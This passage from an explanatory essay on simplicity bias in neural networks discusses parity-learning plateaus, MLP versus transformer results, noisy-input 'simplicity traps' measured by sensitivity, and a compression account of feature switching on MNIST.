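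Boosting with two-leaf trees, which cannot represent such a product, never improves on a constant prediction. The best constant is 0.5, which leaves residuals of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Splitting on either input puts one positive and one negative residual in each leaf, so both leaves average zero and the first tree changes nothing.

Parity extends XOR to $k$ bits by testing whether the number of ones is odd. As with the earlier product of four inputs, knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help a network predict the answer. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that standard networks can still learn parity, in a number of steps close to the theoretical limit for methods of this kind. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. As Paren (2026) summarizes their explanation in *Sometimes less is more*, a "Fourier gap", a difference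 between the signals from relevant and irrelevant inputs, grows gradually during the plateau without affecting the loss.

So the network makes progress in its weights, but it does not pass through a series of better and better classifiers. This is a problem for both the 2019 conjecture and the boosting hypothesis, because there is no informative $g_1$ for the network to learn and retain. The first function that predicts the label better than chance already uses all the relevant bits. Staircase targets are easier because they supply intermediate functions that predict the label better than chance using only some of those bits.

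### The same parity, two architectures

The effect of the data also depends on the architecture. Paren trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or fully connected networks) and small GPT-style transformers on parity tasks in which about half of the input bits were relevant. With 10,000 training steps and 8,000 examples, both reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the MLP's limit rose to 22 bits, but the transformer did worse. When trained on a stream of examples that never repeated, the transformer failed on inputs longer than 10 bits.

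The accuracies for 18-bit inputs show why. In the "scaled" columns, the number of steps grows with the dataset, so the model trains on each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Scaled steps: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

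The transformer memorizes the data when given few examples. When given many, it is still at chance after 10,000 steps, even on its own training data, but solves the task perfectly after 100,000, so stopping early would make the function seem impossible for the model to learn. More varied data can slow learning even when each example appears equally often. With 22-bit inputs, training accuracy was 90% for 24,000 examples but 77% for 240,000, although the larger set was trained for ten times as many steps. Paren suggests that more diverse data weaken the useful signal in each update relative to the noise, but did not test this.

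Paren also flipped a share of the labels at random. The transformers coped better with this noise than the MLPs, which tended to memorize the wrong labels, but the MLPs coped better with longer inputs. In another experiment, the data contained five easy features, each agreeing with the label 60% of the time, and one harder parity that always gave the right answer. With 8,000 examples and easy features of four or six bits, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the parity once its input reached 10 bits, so learning the easy features didn't lead to learning the harder one.

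The comparison between architectures is only loosely controlled, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, a lower learning rate and more regularization. Both models used versions of Adam, so the results give little evidence about plain SGD.

### Noisy inputs and a simple trap

In Paren's noisy tasks the labels were wrong. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, left the labels correct and flipped some of the input bits instead, then tested whether transformers had learned the true function by giving them clean inputs. Their measure of complexity is sensitivity, the expected number of input bits whose flip, one at a time, would change the answer:

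$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\left(f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with bit } i \text{ flipped})\right)$$

Noise can make a simpler function the better one to learn. Suppose the label is 1 only if three random bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 0.3 before the network receives it. When the network receives three ones, the original bits were all ones only $0.7^3$, or 34%, of the time, so the best guess is still 0. Always answering 0 is right 87.5% of the time, while applying the true rule to the noisy bits is right only 83.6% of the time. The constant is also simpler, with a sensitivity of zero compared with 0.75 for the true rule.

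For parity and for majority votes among an odd number of bits, the true function is still the most accurate one on noisy inputs. Transformers did well on both. On sparse majority tasks with moderate noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. But on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, the transformers typically failed to learn the true function, even though their accuracy on new noisy data was nearly optimal.

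That failure alone doesn't demonstrate a simplicity bias, because the function the transformers learned was also the more accurate one. Peters and colleagues therefore chose a target for which a much less sensitive function was almost exactly as accurate on the noisy data. The transformers still converged to the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that penalized low sensitivity, some transformers learned the target, but only in a narrow range of penalty strengths. (The paper's abstract says the penalty was on high sensitivity, but the experiment and its formula penalize low sensitivity.) LSTMs failed on the same task by memorizing the training data.

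Boosting might well stop at the same place, because once the simple function is nearly as accurate as the target, a more complex one would barely reduce the residuals. The trap is compatible with a boosting account, but it also shows that a learner moving from simple to complex functions can stop before it reaches the true one. Peters and colleagues suggest that noisy text could hinder language models in a similar way on tasks such as arithmetic, where a small change in the input changes the answer. But they tested only random bit flips, at rates that may be higher than in natural data.

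### How more data changes the preferred feature

The amount of data also matters in the compression account of Marty and colleagues, where a network settles on the model with the smallest total description. If a model $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe and wastes $D(p)$ bits per label, the total for $N$ examples is

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

up to a constant that is the same for all models. If a model based on colour costs 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, and one based on shape costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1, shape becomes the cheaper choice when $N$ exceeds $900/0.4 = 2{,}250$.

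Marty and colleagues tested such predictions on MNIST digits with two extra clues, a colour and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. Colour was easy to use but less reliable than the digit's shape. The watermarks were more informative than shape, but the network had to memorize a bank of patterns to use them. In the colour experiment, networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape rose with the size of the dataset, then fell as networks came to rely on the watermarks. Across all variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

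This is less surprising given how they estimated $L(p)$. They trained networks on growing amounts of data containing only one useful feature, and added up the extra loss before the predictions became good. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory successfully uses these measurements to make a prediction about competing features, but it doesn't explain why the network can learn colour from few examples.

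The shift away from shape is a difficulty for the boosting hypothesis, because a booster would keep the shape-based function and add the watermark as a correction. In the compression account, the better model replaces the other. The real networks fell between the two, with a gradual shift and a mixture of both features near the switching point. However, a separate network was trained for each dataset size, so the experiment does not show whether a single network would drop shape partway through training or never come to rely on it.
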